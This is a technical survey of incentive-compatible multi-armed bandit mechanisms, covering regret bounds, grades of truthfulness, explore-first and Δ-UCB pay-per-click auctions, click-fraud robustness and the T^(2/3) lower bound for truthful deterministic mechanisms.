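# Incentive-compatible bandit mechanisms: learning unknown rewards from agents who may misreport

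## Agents, reports and unknown rewards

An incentive-compatible bandit mechanism is a rule for allocating goods, services or tasks over many rounds when the value of each allocation is unknown at the start and some of the evidence comes from agents who may lie. To design such mechanisms, researchers began to combine multi-armed bandit theory with mechanism design in the late 2000s, mostly with online advertising auctions in mind. Bandit theory, which goes back to Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials, studies how to learn by trying options when trying a worse one means giving up reward. Mechanism design studies rules that give self-interested agents good reason to tell the truth.

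In an organization whose teams share a pool of machines, a central planner may decide each morning which team runs on which machine. A team learns how well its jobs run on a new machine only by running them there, and the planner then has to rely on what the team reports. *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues, 2020) starts from a shared cluster of this kind. A team that understates its needs gets too little and misses its targets, while a team that overstates them takes capacity that others could have used. The paper cites earlier applied research that found data centres usually running at 30 to 50 percent of capacity while most users still missed their service targets.

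In an invented example, a planner assigns two teams to two machines, one team to each, and a day's work earns a team a reward between 0 and 1. Team 1 would average 0.9 on machine A and 0.8 on machine B. Team 2 would average 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. The best assignment puts team 1 on B and team 2 on A, for a total of 1.6 a day; the reverse yields 1.1. A planner who does not know these averages has to try both assignments for a while, and each day on the worse one reduces the total reward by 0.5. Once team 1 has tried both machines, it has a motive to report that B is nearly useless. If it claims an average of 0.1 on B and the planner believes it, the better assignment appears to be worth 0.9 and the worse one 1.1. The planner then gives team 1 machine A, which raises team 1's reward by 0.1 a day and lowers team 2's by 0.6.

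### Learning from bandit feedback

In a basic bandit problem, with no misreporting, a planner has K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and T rounds. In each round the planner picks one arm and collects a reward that varies by chance around a fixed average, the arm's mean reward. In the cluster, an arm is a whole assignment of teams to machines. The planner sees only the chosen arm's reward, a restriction known as bandit feedback, and so can learn about an assignment only by using it.

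Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the best mean. The difference Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) is the gap of arm a. Regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a_t is the arm chosen in round t. It is the sum of the gaps of all the arms the planner actually used. A planner who never learns anything loses a constant amount per round, so regret grows in proportion to T. Learning means regret that grows more slowly than that.

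How many trials does it take to trust an average? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, supplies the answer for independent rewards between 0 and 1. After n samples of an arm, the observed average lies within

r = √(2 log T / n)

of the true mean, except with probability at most 2/T⁴. The range from r below the average to r above it is the confidence interval. With T = 10,000, two hundred samples give a radius of about 0.30 and eight hundred give about 0.15: halving the error takes four times the data. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ therefore takes on the order of log T/Δ² samples of each. The inequality applies to rewards, of course. It offers no protection against a number that somebody made up.

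The simplest way to use these intervals is explore-then-commit. The planner samples every arm a fixed number of times and then, in every remaining round, plays the arm with the highest average. If the exploration length is well chosen, expected regret grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of arms. The next section derives this length.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules do better by making a fresh decision in every round. UCB1, the best-known of them, picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence radius r. An arm can score well because its average reward is high or because the planner has hardly tried it. Suppose all the confidence intervals hold and the rule picks arm a. The upper bound of a is then at least the upper bound of the best arm, which is at least μ*. Since the upper bound of a exceeds its true mean by at most 2r,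 the gap of a is also at most 2r. The radius shrinks with every use, so an arm with gap Δ drops out after roughly 8 log T/Δ² uses. Slivkins derives two bounds from this: regret of order √(KT log T) in the worst case, and regret that grows only like log T when the gaps stay fixed. The choice of rule matters a good deal, since for a million rounds T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

Explore-then-commit is slower than UCB1, but it separates the rounds that supply the evidence from the rounds that depend on it. Under UCB1, every reward affects every later choice. When the rewards are reports, a team that slightly misreports one number today can change which machine it gets tomorrow, and it might even accept a bad week to get a better month.

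### Reports, allocations and payments

A mechanism has an allocation rule, which turns reports into an outcome, and often a payment rule, which turns them into charges. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, use the standard model in which each agent i has one private number x_i, the value of a unit of whatever the planner hands out. The agents submit bids, together written b. Agent i then receives an amount A_i(b), pays P_i(b), and ends with utility

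u_i = x_i·A_i(b) − P_i(b).

The mechanism is truthful if bidding x_i maximizes this utility whatever the others bid. It is individually rational if an agent who bids truthfully never ends up with negative utility. Babaioff and colleagues want individual rationality to hold for every random outcome, since a guarantee that holds only on average still allows a very large loss in some outcomes.

The classic example is the second-price auction. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid. Lucking-Reiley notes that economists generally credit him with the idea. Suppose the item is worth 10 to you and the highest rival bid is B. If B is 7, any bid above 7 wins and costs you 7, so bidding more than 10 changes nothing and bidding less than 7 forgoes a profit of 3. If B is 12, you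 can win only by bidding above 12, and then you lose 2. Your bid determines whether you win but not the price, so bidding 10 is best even if you know nothing about the other bidders, and an honest bidder never loses money.

The same reasoning extends to any allocation rule that is monotone, meaning that a higher bid, with the other bids fixed, never gets an agent less. Myerson proved in 1981 for single-item auctions, and Archer and Tardos in 2001 for a wider class, that monotone rules are exactly the ones that some payment rule can make truthful. If an agent who receives nothing also pays nothing, the payment must equal the bid times the amount received, minus the area under the curve that shows what the agent would have received at each lower bid. In the second-price auction, that curve jumps from 0 to 1 at B, so for a winning bid b the area is b − B and the payment is B. To calculate the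 payment, the planner must know what the agent would have received at lower bids the agent did not make. This is simple arithmetic in a one-off auction, but a serious obstacle when the answer depends on trials that never took place.

With several items and several winners, the corresponding mechanism is VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. The planner chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. We can apply this to the two teams, assuming for now that they know their averages. If team 1 is honest, it gets machine B and pays nothing, because team 2 gets 0.8 from machine A whether team 1 is there or not. If team 1 pretends that B is useless, it gets A and pays 0.6, which is how much team 2 loses by not getting A. Team 1 then keeps 0.3 a day instead of 0.8, so the lie that helped it without payments now leaves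 it 0.5 a day worse off.

Some mechanisms encourage truthful reports without payments. Max-min fairness, a rule implemented in cluster software such as Hadoop and Spark, divides a single resource by serving the smallest requests in full and splitting the remainder among the other users. Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues give the example of four users with equal claims who need 0.1, 0.28, 0.4 and 0.5 of a cluster and receive 0.1, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.31. A user who asks for too much gains at best capacity she cannot use, and one who asks for too little may not get enough. Papers in this literature usually call truthful mechanisms strategyproof. *Credit Fairness* (2026), which concerns shared resource pools, argues that this property matters in practice because a system can optimize only for the demands users report, so false reports put efficiency at risk.

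Both VCG and max-min fairness assume that agents know what they need. The teams in the opening case do not, at least not yet.

### Grades of truthfulness

"Truthful" covers several different promises, and a regret bound means little until one knows which promise comes with it.

The strongest incentive guarantee is dominant-strategy truthfulness, under which an agent gains nothing by lying, whatever the other agents do. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) require this for every possible pattern of ad clicks in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*. Even after learning every click, including those that other ads would have received, an advertiser who bid truthfully would not want to have bid differently. The guarantee does not depend on agents' beliefs or attitudes to risk.

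Truthfulness in expectation can average over different sources of randomness. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins separate the planner's own coin flips, which the planner controls, from randomness in nature, such as whether a user clicks, where agents and planner may disagree about the odds. They call a mechanism ex-post truthful if it is truthful for every pattern of clicks, on average over the coins alone. A mechanism that is truthful for every result of the coins is universally truthful. The weakest version averages over both coins and clicks. Under any version that averages, a lie gains nothing in expectation, but an agent who learned how the draw came out might find that another bid would have been better that time.

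Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) also averages over beliefs. The agents and the planner share a prior, a probability distribution over whatever is unknown, and each agent does best on average over that prior by reporting truthfully if the others do too. An agent who holds different beliefs, or who suspects the others of lying, may still expect to gain by lying. In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) avoid priors because a planner may have no way to know the distribution in advance.

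Some mechanisms guarantee only asymptotic truthfulness. Let U be an agent's total utility over T rounds from honest reporting, and let U′ be its total from another strategy. The mechanism is asymptotically truthful if the expected value of U′ − U grows more slowly than T for every such strategy, regardless of how the other agents behave. A Nash version requires this only when the others are honest. The total gain from lying can still grow without limit. If it grows like T^(2/3), a liar could be ahead by about 10,000 after a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. Asymptotic truthfulness is weaker than Bayesian truthfulness in that it allows a small gain per round from lying, but it needs no prior.

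Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins doubt that a small gain from lying is harmless. An agent may lie a great deal for a small profit, and an agent who expects others to lie may gain more by lying too, so the outcome can be far from the one the planner intended. The three researchers accept approximate truthfulness where agents would lie only for a significant gain. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in many applications, especially where agents do not know their own values. That seems right for a team with three days' experience of a machine, but less convincing for a firm that can afford to hire someone to look for profitable lies.

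The most permissive grade is a bounded incentive ratio. In *Sequential Blocked Matching*, Bishop, Mandal and colleagues (2021) divide an agent's utility from truthful reporting by its utility from the best misreport. The incentive ratio is the smallest value this fraction can take, and a ratio of 1 means the mechanism is truthful. (Their printed formula has a maximum where the worst case calls for a minimum.) With a ratio of 0.8, a lie can raise an agent's utility by as much as a quarter, and the definition does not require that advantage to shrink over time. Their mechanism guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, which a later section explains. The main argument for so loose a guarantee is that the best lie may be too hard to compute, in which case telling the truth is a decent substitute. For agents who are still learning, Bishop and colleagues combine this relaxation with the asymptotic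 one. Their α-IC regret is α times the reward from the best reporting policy, minus the reward from truthful reporting. If this regret grows more slowly than T, a truthful agent earns, in the long run, at least a share α of what the best lie would earn.

Some authors invert the ratio, putting the payoff from lying in the numerator. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) gives an example where this ratio can tend to infinity, in which an agent reaches a bad market equilibrium by reporting honestly and a good one by lying.

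### Who knows what

Which of these grades is within reach depends on who holds the missing information.

In a pay-per-click auction, advertisers know what a click is worth to them, but nobody knows how often users will click. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins have each advertiser bid once, before the first round. The planner then shows one advertisement per round, sees whether the user clicks, and collects payments at the end. To choose well, the planner needs to know both the value of a click and the click rate. An advertisement worth 2 per click that 5 percent of users click yields 0.10 per showing, while one worth 1 that 12 percent click yields 0.12. The advertiser can misreport only the value of a click, through its single bid. The same approach has spread to procurement, where sellers bid to supply a buyer. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) describes work by Patra,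 Damle, Padala and Gujar on truthful auctions for choosing among providers of large language models.

The machine-sharing teams, by contrast, do not know their own values, and only they see their rewards. In the model of Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, an agent receives an allocation, experiences a reward, and then reports a number that may differ from that reward. The agent can therefore try to manipulate the mechanism in every round, and can accept losses early to do better later. However, *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Bandit Feedback* (2021) points out that application developers find it easier to say how well an allocation performed once they have used it, and that software can often send the report for them.

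Now suppose each agent arrives only once, like a visitor looking for a restaurant. The planner has the records of earlier visitors and can recommend a place, perhaps after asking about the visitor's type, meaning private facts such as tastes. The visitor may misstate the type or ignore the advice. Agents have little reason to explore, because the benefits go to people who arrive later. Slivkins calls this problem incentivized exploration. The planner's main tool is control over what each agent learns. The natural standard is Bayesian, which means that following the recommendation must be the agent's best choice given the prior and the recommendation.

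Finally, agents may report only a ranking of their options, not how much they value each one. In the model of Bishop and colleagues, agents learn from experience which services suit them and report their rankings to the planner. The services, such as processors or freelance contractors, are unavailable for a while after each assignment. Even honest rankings omit information the planner needs. Teams 1 and 2 both prefer machine A, so their truthful rankings are identical, although team 2 needs A badly and team 1 hardly cares. A planner who assigns A by coin toss averages a total reward of 1.35 a day, when 1.6 was possible. Bishop and colleagues measure such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total to the total the mechanism reaches from honest rankings.

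## Exploring in rounds that no report can affect

In a pay-per-click auction, the planner counts the clicks itself, so an advertiser can misreport only what a click is worth. Bids still affect what the planner learns, however. A planner who ranks advertisements by bid times estimated click rate shows high bidders' advertisements more often and so learns more about them. Later allocations and prices then depend on that uneven evidence.

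### How a bid changes what the planner learns

Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, study a straightforward combination of a UCB rule and a second-price auction. Advertisers submit new bids in every round. The planner multiplies each bid by an upper confidence bound on the click rate and shows the advertisement with the highest score. If the user clicks, the winner pays the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own upper bound. The estimates come from earlier rounds, so the current bid cannot change them, and an advertiser who cares only about the current round does best by bidding truthfully. Feng and colleagues call this property stage-wise incentive compatibility.

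An advertiser who cares about its total payoff over all rounds can do much better by lying. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and two advertisements, each of which users click half the time. A click is worth 1.5 to advertiser 1 and 1 to advertiser 2. If everyone knew the click rates, advertiser 1 would win every round and pay 1 per click. Under the UCB rule with honest bids, the planner shows advertisement 2 whenever its score overtakes advertisement 1's. If the observed averages stay at their true values, that happens about 150 times, which is too few to bring the upper bound on advertisement 2's click rate below about 0.8. This high bound keeps the runner-up's score just below the winner's, so advertiser 1 pays almost 1.5 per click and earns almost nothing.

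If advertiser 1 instead bids close to zero for the first 2,000 rounds, the planner shows advertisement 2 in all of them, and the upper bound on its click rate falls to about 0.58. When advertiser 1 then bids honestly, it wins every remaining round and never pays more than about 1.08 per click. It gives up 2,000 nearly worthless rounds and earns more than 1,600 over the other 8,000.

The high price in the honest case is an example of a general result. Feng and colleagues measure regret as the revenue lost relative to a second-price auction that uses the true click rates. They prove that when values are fixed and the best advertisement leads by a constant gap, regret is negative and proportional to T. The planner earns more than it would if it knew the click rates, because it never learns the runner-up's click rate well. Their proof assumes that advertisers consider only the current round,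 whereas a patient advertiser has a strong incentive to reduce the planner's extra revenue.

Errors about the winner's own click rate work in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues give an example with two advertisements that both have a click rate of 0.5, where a click is worth 2 to one advertiser and 1 to the other. If the planner overestimates the winner's rate as 0.8, the planner's expected revenue per round drops from 0.5 to 0.3125. An advertiser thus gains when the planner overestimates its click rate or underestimates a rival's. Bids cause such errors indirectly, by affecting how often each advertisement is displayed. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2023) discusses a cruder method, a bot that clicks on its owner's advertisement or views rival ones without clicking.

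### A price that depends on unseen clicks

One could try to repair the UCB rule with better prices. Suppose each advertiser bids once and the planner settles all payments at the end. If raising a bid never reduces an advertiser's clicks, the payment formula from the previous section applies. Each advertiser pays its bid times its clicks, minus the area under the curve of its clicks at lower bids, but that area is difficult to calculate.

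A two-round example shows why. Suppose the planner gives each advertisement a click-rate index of 0.8 before any trial, 0.9 after one click and 0.4 after one display without a click. In each round, it shows the advertisement with the highest product of index and bid. Advertiser 2 bids 1. Advertiser 1 values a click at 1.2 and bids that amount. Its advertisement appears in both rounds and gets two clicks.

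At any bid between 1 and 1.2, advertiser 1 would still have received both clicks. At a bid below 1, advertisement 2 would have appeared first. If the user had clicked on it, it would have appeared again and advertiser 1 would have received no clicks, so the area is 0.4 and the correct payment is 2.0. If the user had ignored it, its index would have fallen to 0.4, and advertiser 1 would have won the second round, and one click, with any bid above 0.5. In that case, the area is 0.9 and the correct payment is 1.5. The planner cannot determine which payment is correct because it never showed advertisement 2.

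Guessing whether the user would have clicked advertisement 2 does not help, because a wrong guess in either direction can make misreporting profitable. If the planner charges 2.0 and the user would have ignored advertisement 2, advertiser 1 makes 0.4 by bidding honestly but would have made 0.7 by bidding 0.9 and buying one click for 0.5. If the planner charges 1.5 and the user would have clicked, an advertiser who values a click at 0.9 can bid 1.2, buy two clicks for 1.5 and make 0.3 instead of nothing.

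In their 2008 paper on truthful bandit mechanisms, Babaioff and colleagues prove this generally for two advertisers. They call a round influential if, for some bids, a different click result in that round would change a later allocation. A mechanism is exploration-separated if bids do not affect whose ad appears in influential rounds. They show that a truthful mechanism must be exploration-separated if it is deterministic, does not depend on the currency unit, has payments that shrink to zero as the bid does, and meets a technical condition that rules out some odd ways of breaking ties.

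The proof starts from an influential round in which the display depends on bids. If advertiser 1 raises its bid enough to take that round from advertisement 2, the planner cannot see whether users would have clicked on advertisement 2. Yet that click still affects what advertiser 1 would have received at a lower bid. Babaioff and colleagues also show that under a truthful mechanism, raising a bid can never make an advertiser lose a display in any single round. The hidden click therefore changes the area in only one direction, and its effects at different bids cannot cancel. Click patterns that differ only in this hidden click then require different payments, but the planner cannot tell which pattern occurred.

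An early mechanism failed because bids could affect its exploration. Gonen and Pavlov (2007), in *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism*, proposed to show all the remaining advertisers in turn, score each by estimated click rate times bid, and drop any whose score fell too far below the best. The winner of a click paid a second-price charge, and Gonen and Pavlov claimed that the mechanism was truthful with high probability. But a higher bid can eliminate a rival sooner, and the planner then never sees the clicks that the correct price depends on. Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, point out that the only pricing that would make this allocation truthful requires unobserved clicks. Babaioff and colleagues write that Gonen and Pavlov confirmed the problem to them.

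### The explore-first mechanism

Babaioff and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding before any bids arrive which rounds will supply the evidence. Their mechanism, which they call naive, is explore-then-commit with a second-price charge. For k advertisers and a fixed exploration length T₀, it works like this:

1. Each advertiser i submits one bid, b_i.
2. The planner shows each advertisement in T₀ rounds, in rotation and free of charge, and counts its clicks, c_i.
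3. In every remaining round the planner shows the advertisement with the highest c_i·b_i.
4. For each click in those remaining rounds, the winner pays the second-highest of these scores divided by its own c_i. Nobody else pays anything.

In the previous section's example, one advertisement is worth 2 per click and has a click rate of 5 percent, and the other is worth 1 per click and has a rate of 12 percent. After 9,500 free displays each, they have about 475 and 1,140 clicks, and honest bids give scores of 950 and 1,140. The second advertiser wins and pays 950/1,140, or about 0.83 per click. The first advertiser would have to bid more than 2.40 to win, and would then pay 2.40 per click for clicks worth 2.

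The proof of truthfulness is the same as for Vickrey's second-price auction. Advertiser i faces a price p_i, equal to the highest rival score divided by c_i. The rotation is the same whatever anyone bids, so b_i cannot affect any click count and therefore cannot affect p_i. The bid decides only whether advertiser i wins, which happens if b_i is above p_i, so bidding the true value is best. This holds for all rival bids and every pattern of clicks, so the mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful.

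The free rounds follow from the payment formula. Let W be the number of clicks the winner gets after the exploration phase. At bids below p_i it would have received c_i clicks in total, and at bids above p_i it would have received c_i + W. The formula gives

b_i·(c_i + W) − [b_i·c_i + (b_i − p_i)·W] = p_i·W.

The exploration clicks cancel out of the payment because the advertiser gets them whatever it bids. This leaves only the second-price charge, which the planner can compute from numbers it has observed.

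However, the planner must ignore all clicks after the exploration phase, even if they show that it picked the wrong winner. If it used them to reconsider its choice, bids would decide who appears in influential rounds. The free displays are also open to abuse. Gonen and Pavlov observe that when a search engine samples newcomers to learn about them, advertisers have an incentive to keep returning as "new" ones and to enter many auctions in which a click is worth very little to them. The explore-first model avoids this by fixing the k advertisers in advance.

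Devanur and Kakade, whose goal was revenue, independently found nearly the same mechanism. Their version lets advertisers change their bids in every round. After the free phase, the planner fixes an upper confidence bound for each click rate and uses these bounds as weights in a separate second-price auction in each remaining round. Such an auction is truthful for any positive weights that the bids cannot alter, so estimation errors can reduce revenue but give no advertiser a reason to lie. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (Gatti, Lazaric and Trovò, 2014) extends the approach to pages with several advertising slots.

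### How long to explore

The planner must choose T₀. If the phase is too short, the planner may pick a poor winner, and if it is too long, the planner wastes rounds on advertisements it will never use again. Regret here is the loss in welfare, where welfare is the total value of clicks to the advertisers. Payments do not affect regret, because the planner receives whatever the advertisers pay.

Let v_max be the highest possible value of a click. Exploration takes k·T₀ rounds and loses at most v_max in each, so it loses at most k·T₀·v_max in total.

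For the later rounds, Babaioff and colleagues use the radius r = √(8 log T / T₀). After T₀ displays, each observed click rate lies within r of the true rate μ, except with negligible probability. Suppose the planner picks advertisement i although j is better. Since i had the higher score and bids are honest,

(μ_i + r)·v_i ≥ (observed rate of i)·v_i ≥ (observed rate of j)·v_j ≥ (μ_j − r)·v_j.

Rearranging shows that j is better than i by at most r·(v_i + v_j) per round, which is at most 2r·v_max. The total loss from choosing the wrong winner over T rounds is therefore at most 2r·v_max·T.

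Without the constants, the two losses are k·T₀ and T·√(log T / T₀). One rises with T₀ and the other falls, so their sum is of the smallest possible order when they are equal:

k·T₀ = T·√(log T / T₀), which gives T₀ = (T/k)^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3).

Substituting this back gives regret of order k^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3). Babaioff and colleagues state the bound with a slightly larger power of the logarithm than their two terms require. The argument applies to explore-then-commit with or without advertisers, because it needs only k options, bounded rewards and estimates whose error shrinks like 1/√T₀. The next section shows that truthful deterministic mechanisms of this kind cannot improve on the T^(2/3) rate.

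For k = 4 and T = 1,000,000, (T/k)^(2/3) is about 3,970 and (log T)^(1/3) is about 2.4, so each advertiser gets about 9,500 free rounds. That is 38,000 in total, or 3.8 percent of all rounds. The share falls slowly as the horizon grows, from 15 percent for 10,000 rounds to 0.4 percent for a billion.

The formula is a better guide to how the length should grow than to its exact value. Restoring the constants multiplies T₀ by 2, or by about 1.26 if the planner uses the Hoeffding radius from the previous section, which is half as wide. The guarantee is also very loose at this scale. For clicks worth at most 1, it allows a loss of 38,000 during exploration and another 215,000 afterwards. If users click on 5 to 12 percent of displays, the best advertisement would produce at most 120,000 in total, so the bound exceeds any possible loss. The mechanism would do far better in practice, since 9,500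 displays are enough to estimate a click rate of 5 percent to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

The mechanism remains truthful even if click rates drift, but the regret bound assumes that they stay fixed.

### When the planner can name a gap

The T^(2/3) rate arises because the planner must allow for differences between options so small that detecting them takes a long exploration phase. If the best option leads every other by at least Δ, roughly (log T)/Δ² samples of each are enough to find it, so the phase grows only logarithmically with T.

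Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, build their Δ-UCB mechanism on this fact. The planner chooses Δ, the smallest difference in value per display that it cares about, and gives each advertiser 8·v_max²·log T/Δ² free rounds in rotation. It then computes the upper confidence bounds, picks the advertiser with the highest product of bound and bid, and charges a second price. Unlike standard UCB, the mechanism does not update the bounds after the free rounds, so it is exploration-separated, and the same proof as before shows that it is truthful.

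At the end of the free phase, each confidence interval, multiplied by the value of a click, is no wider than Δ. An advertisement that trails the best by more than Δ therefore cannot have a higher upper bound than the best, unless one of the intervals fails to contain the true rate. Apart from these unlikely failures, the only losses that count come from the free rounds. The total is at most 8k·v_max³·log T/Δ² + 1, where the 1 covers the failures.

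This logarithmic bound applies to what Padmanabhan and colleagues call Δ-regret, which treats any advertisement within Δ of the best as the best. If the true gap is larger than Δ, ordinary regret is also logarithmic. If it is smaller, the planner may lose almost Δ in every round, or nearly 100,000 over a million rounds when Δ = 0.1.

Padmanabhan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because in most applications the gap does not depend on T, whereas the worst-case proofs rely on gaps that shrink as T grows. That is a fair point about those proofs. They also claim that an ordinary UCB algorithm would suffer regret proportional to T if the gap were 1/T. This cannot be right, because with two arms and a gap of 1/T, even choosing the worse arm in all T rounds would lose only 1 in total.

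Whether Δ-UCB needs fewer free rounds than the explore-first mechanism depends on the tolerance and the total number of rounds. With four advertisers, a million rounds and clicks worth at most 1, a tolerance of 0.2 requires about 2,800 free rounds per advertiser, compared with 9,500 for explore-first. A tolerance of 0.1 requires 11,000. To tell apart advertisements worth 0.10 and 0.12 per display, the planner would need 276,000 rounds for each of the four advertisers, which adds up to more than the million available. Over a billion rounds, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 17,000 free rounds per advertiser, compared with 1.1 million for explore-first.

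For advertisers who care about their total utility, Feng and colleagues propose displaying the advertisements in rotation for free until the lower confidence bound of one exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. The planner then fixes its upper estimates and starts to charge. With constant values and a constant gap, they again prove that revenue exceeds the known-rates benchmark by an amount proportional to T. Such a stopping test must compare click rates alone to keep bids out of the learning, because if it compared click rates times bids, an advertiser could end exploration sooner by bidding higher.

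### Spreading exploration over time

An exploration phase at the start is an easy target for click fraud, because a bot that distorts the clicks in the first 38,000 of a million rounds can determine who wins the other 962,000. Xu and colleagues show that random timing removes this weakness. Their ε-greedy mechanism explores in each round with a small fixed probability ε. In an exploration round, the planner shows a random advertisement free of charge. In all other rounds, it runs a second-price auction weighted by click rates from the exploration rounds only. The mechanism remains truthful because bids never influence the weights. If an attacker falsifies the clicks in C rounds without knowing which advertisement the planner will draw, regret is of order k^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + C up to logarithms, even though the planner does not know C.

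Xu and colleagues designed their main mechanism for a harder problem, in which click rates depend on each round's context, such as the user's profile or the time of day. The planner has a fixed set of policies, called experts, each of which assigns an advertisement to every context, and it aims to do as well as the best expert. The paper's title refers to epoch-greedy, an earlier contextual bandit algorithm by Langford and Zhang, but the mechanism is again ε-greedy. It uses the random free rounds to estimate how many clicks each advertiser would get under each expert. In the other rounds, it follows the expert with the highest sum, over all advertisers, of bid times estimated clicks.

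If the planner knew these click probabilities exactly, truthful prices would exist. An advertiser that raises its bid can make the planner switch only to an expert that gives it at least as many clicks on average, so the allocation is monotone. This holds only if advertisers cannot see the context. An advertiser that knew which user was waiting might lose the display by bidding more, because the new expert may give it more clicks overall but none from that user. Xu and colleagues prove that when advertisers can see the context, in general no payment rule can make the choice of the best expert truthful.

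Estimation errors are also more harmful here. Without contexts, the curve of clicks against bids has a single step, and the price is the bid at which that step occurs. With several experts, the curve can have many steps, and the payment depends on their heights, which the planner knows only approximately. Xu and colleagues construct an example with three contexts, three experts and three advertisers, and shift the correct price by 0.001. An advertiser with a value of 0.301 then does best by bidding 0, and one with a value of 0.599 does best by bidding 1. These large misreports earn them only 0.0004 and 0.00006 per round, respectively.

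The paper therefore assumes α-rational advertisers, who bid truthfully unless a lie would gain them more than α in that round. They bid truthfully once the estimates are accurate enough, and regret is then of order k^(4/3)·T^(2/3) + k^(2/3)·T^(1/3)/α², up to logarithms. With four advertisers, ten experts, a million rounds and clicks worth at most 1, the recommended ε makes a third of all rounds free. If advertisers disregard gains of up to 0.1 per round, truthful bidding is guaranteed only after about 680,000 rounds, and it would be guaranteed only after 68 million if they disregard gains of at most 0.01.

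## What truthfulness costs in regret

The explore-first mechanism has worst-case regret on the order of T^(2/3), while UCB1, given honest rewards, has regret of only about √T. No deterministic pay-per-click mechanism for two advertisers can close this gap if it must be truthful for every pattern of clicks. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins proved this for welfare, and Devanur and Kakade independently proved a similar result for revenue. Later mechanisms reach √T, but each guarantees only a weaker form of truthfulness.

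### Which allocation rules have computable prices

As the previous section explained, a truthful deterministic mechanism for two advertisers must be exploration-separated, so bids cannot affect whose advertisement appears in an influential round. This is half of a theorem by Babaioff and colleagues about deterministic rules that do not depend on the currency unit. Such a rule has truthful prices that the planner can compute from observed clicks if and only if it is exploration-separated and pointwise monotone, meaning that raising a bid never makes an advertiser lose a display in any round.

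Ordinary monotonicity concerns only an advertiser's total clicks, so the round-by-round version needs its own argument. Suppose advertiser 1 would win round t with a low bid but lose it with a higher one. Consider two click patterns that have no clicks after round t and differ only in whether the user would click advertisement 1 in that round. The advertiser would receive a different number of clicks under each pattern at bids around the low one, so the area in the payment formula differs too. If the advertiser made the higher bid, its ad was not shown in round t, so the planner does not know which of the two payments to charge.

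Separation is needed because of the hidden click described in the previous section. To apply pointwise monotonicity there, the proof uses the first later round that the click can affect, so that the two click patterns lead to identical allocations until then.

For the converse, the planner has to work out what an advertiser would have received at a lower bid. It can do this by simulating the auction with that bid. Under a pointwise monotone rule, the advertiser only loses displays in the simulation, and other advertisers get them. The planner never observed the clicks on these reassigned displays, but it can fill them in arbitrarily because separation guarantees that they do not affect what this advertiser gets later.

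The theorem also needs a technical condition that excludes rules whose behaviour changes only at isolated bids. Babaioff and colleagues give a two-round example in which the higher bidder wins both rounds. If the bids are equal, advertiser 1 wins the first round and wins the second only if the user clicked in the first. The first click is therefore influential, even though bids decide who appears in that round. Truthful prices still exist because an exact tie is a single point on the curve and has no area.

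With three or more advertisers, the exact condition is weaker than full separation. If a round can influence what an advertiser gets later, that advertiser must not be able to change which ad the round shows by raising its own bid, though other advertisers may. Babaioff and colleagues recover full separation by also assuming that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a display from one of the other advertisers to another. They left open whether the regret bound below holds without this assumption.

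### The T^(2/3) lower bound

Under full separation, the planner must decide how much to explore without looking at the bids. Suppose users click each of two advertisements half the time, and a click is worth v_max to one advertiser and half as much to the other. Each influential round that shows the less valuable advertisement loses v_max/4. Since bids have no effect on these rounds, the advertisement that appears in more of them could be the less valuable one.

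Suppose instead that both advertisers value a click at v_max, and one advertisement has a click rate of 1/2 + ε. The planner needs on the order of 1/ε² influential rounds to identify it. With many fewer, the planner shows the worse advertisement in a constant fraction of all rounds and loses about εT·v_max. If ε = T^(−1/3), the number of influential rounds needed and the loss from having too few are both of order T^(2/3). With a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and both quantities are around 10,000, ignoring constants.

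An ordinary bandit algorithm avoids this extra regret because it explores at length only when each test adds little regret. If one advertisement is worth twice as much as the other, UCB1 shows the worse one only on the order of log T times. If the two are nearly equal, it keeps testing both, but showing the worse one adds little regret each time. A separated mechanism must explore as though the advertisements were nearly equal, even when the bids show that they are not.

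The formal proof uses relative entropy, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from observations. If one advertisement's click rate rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, the chance that the planner shows any given advertisement in any given round changes by at most ε·√(2N), where N is the expected number of times the planner shows the improved advertisement in influential rounds at its original rate. (The printed claim omits the square root, but the proof includes it and the result does not depend on it.) With ε = 0.01 and N = 300, the chance changes by less than 0.25, which is too little for the planner to respond properly to the improvement.

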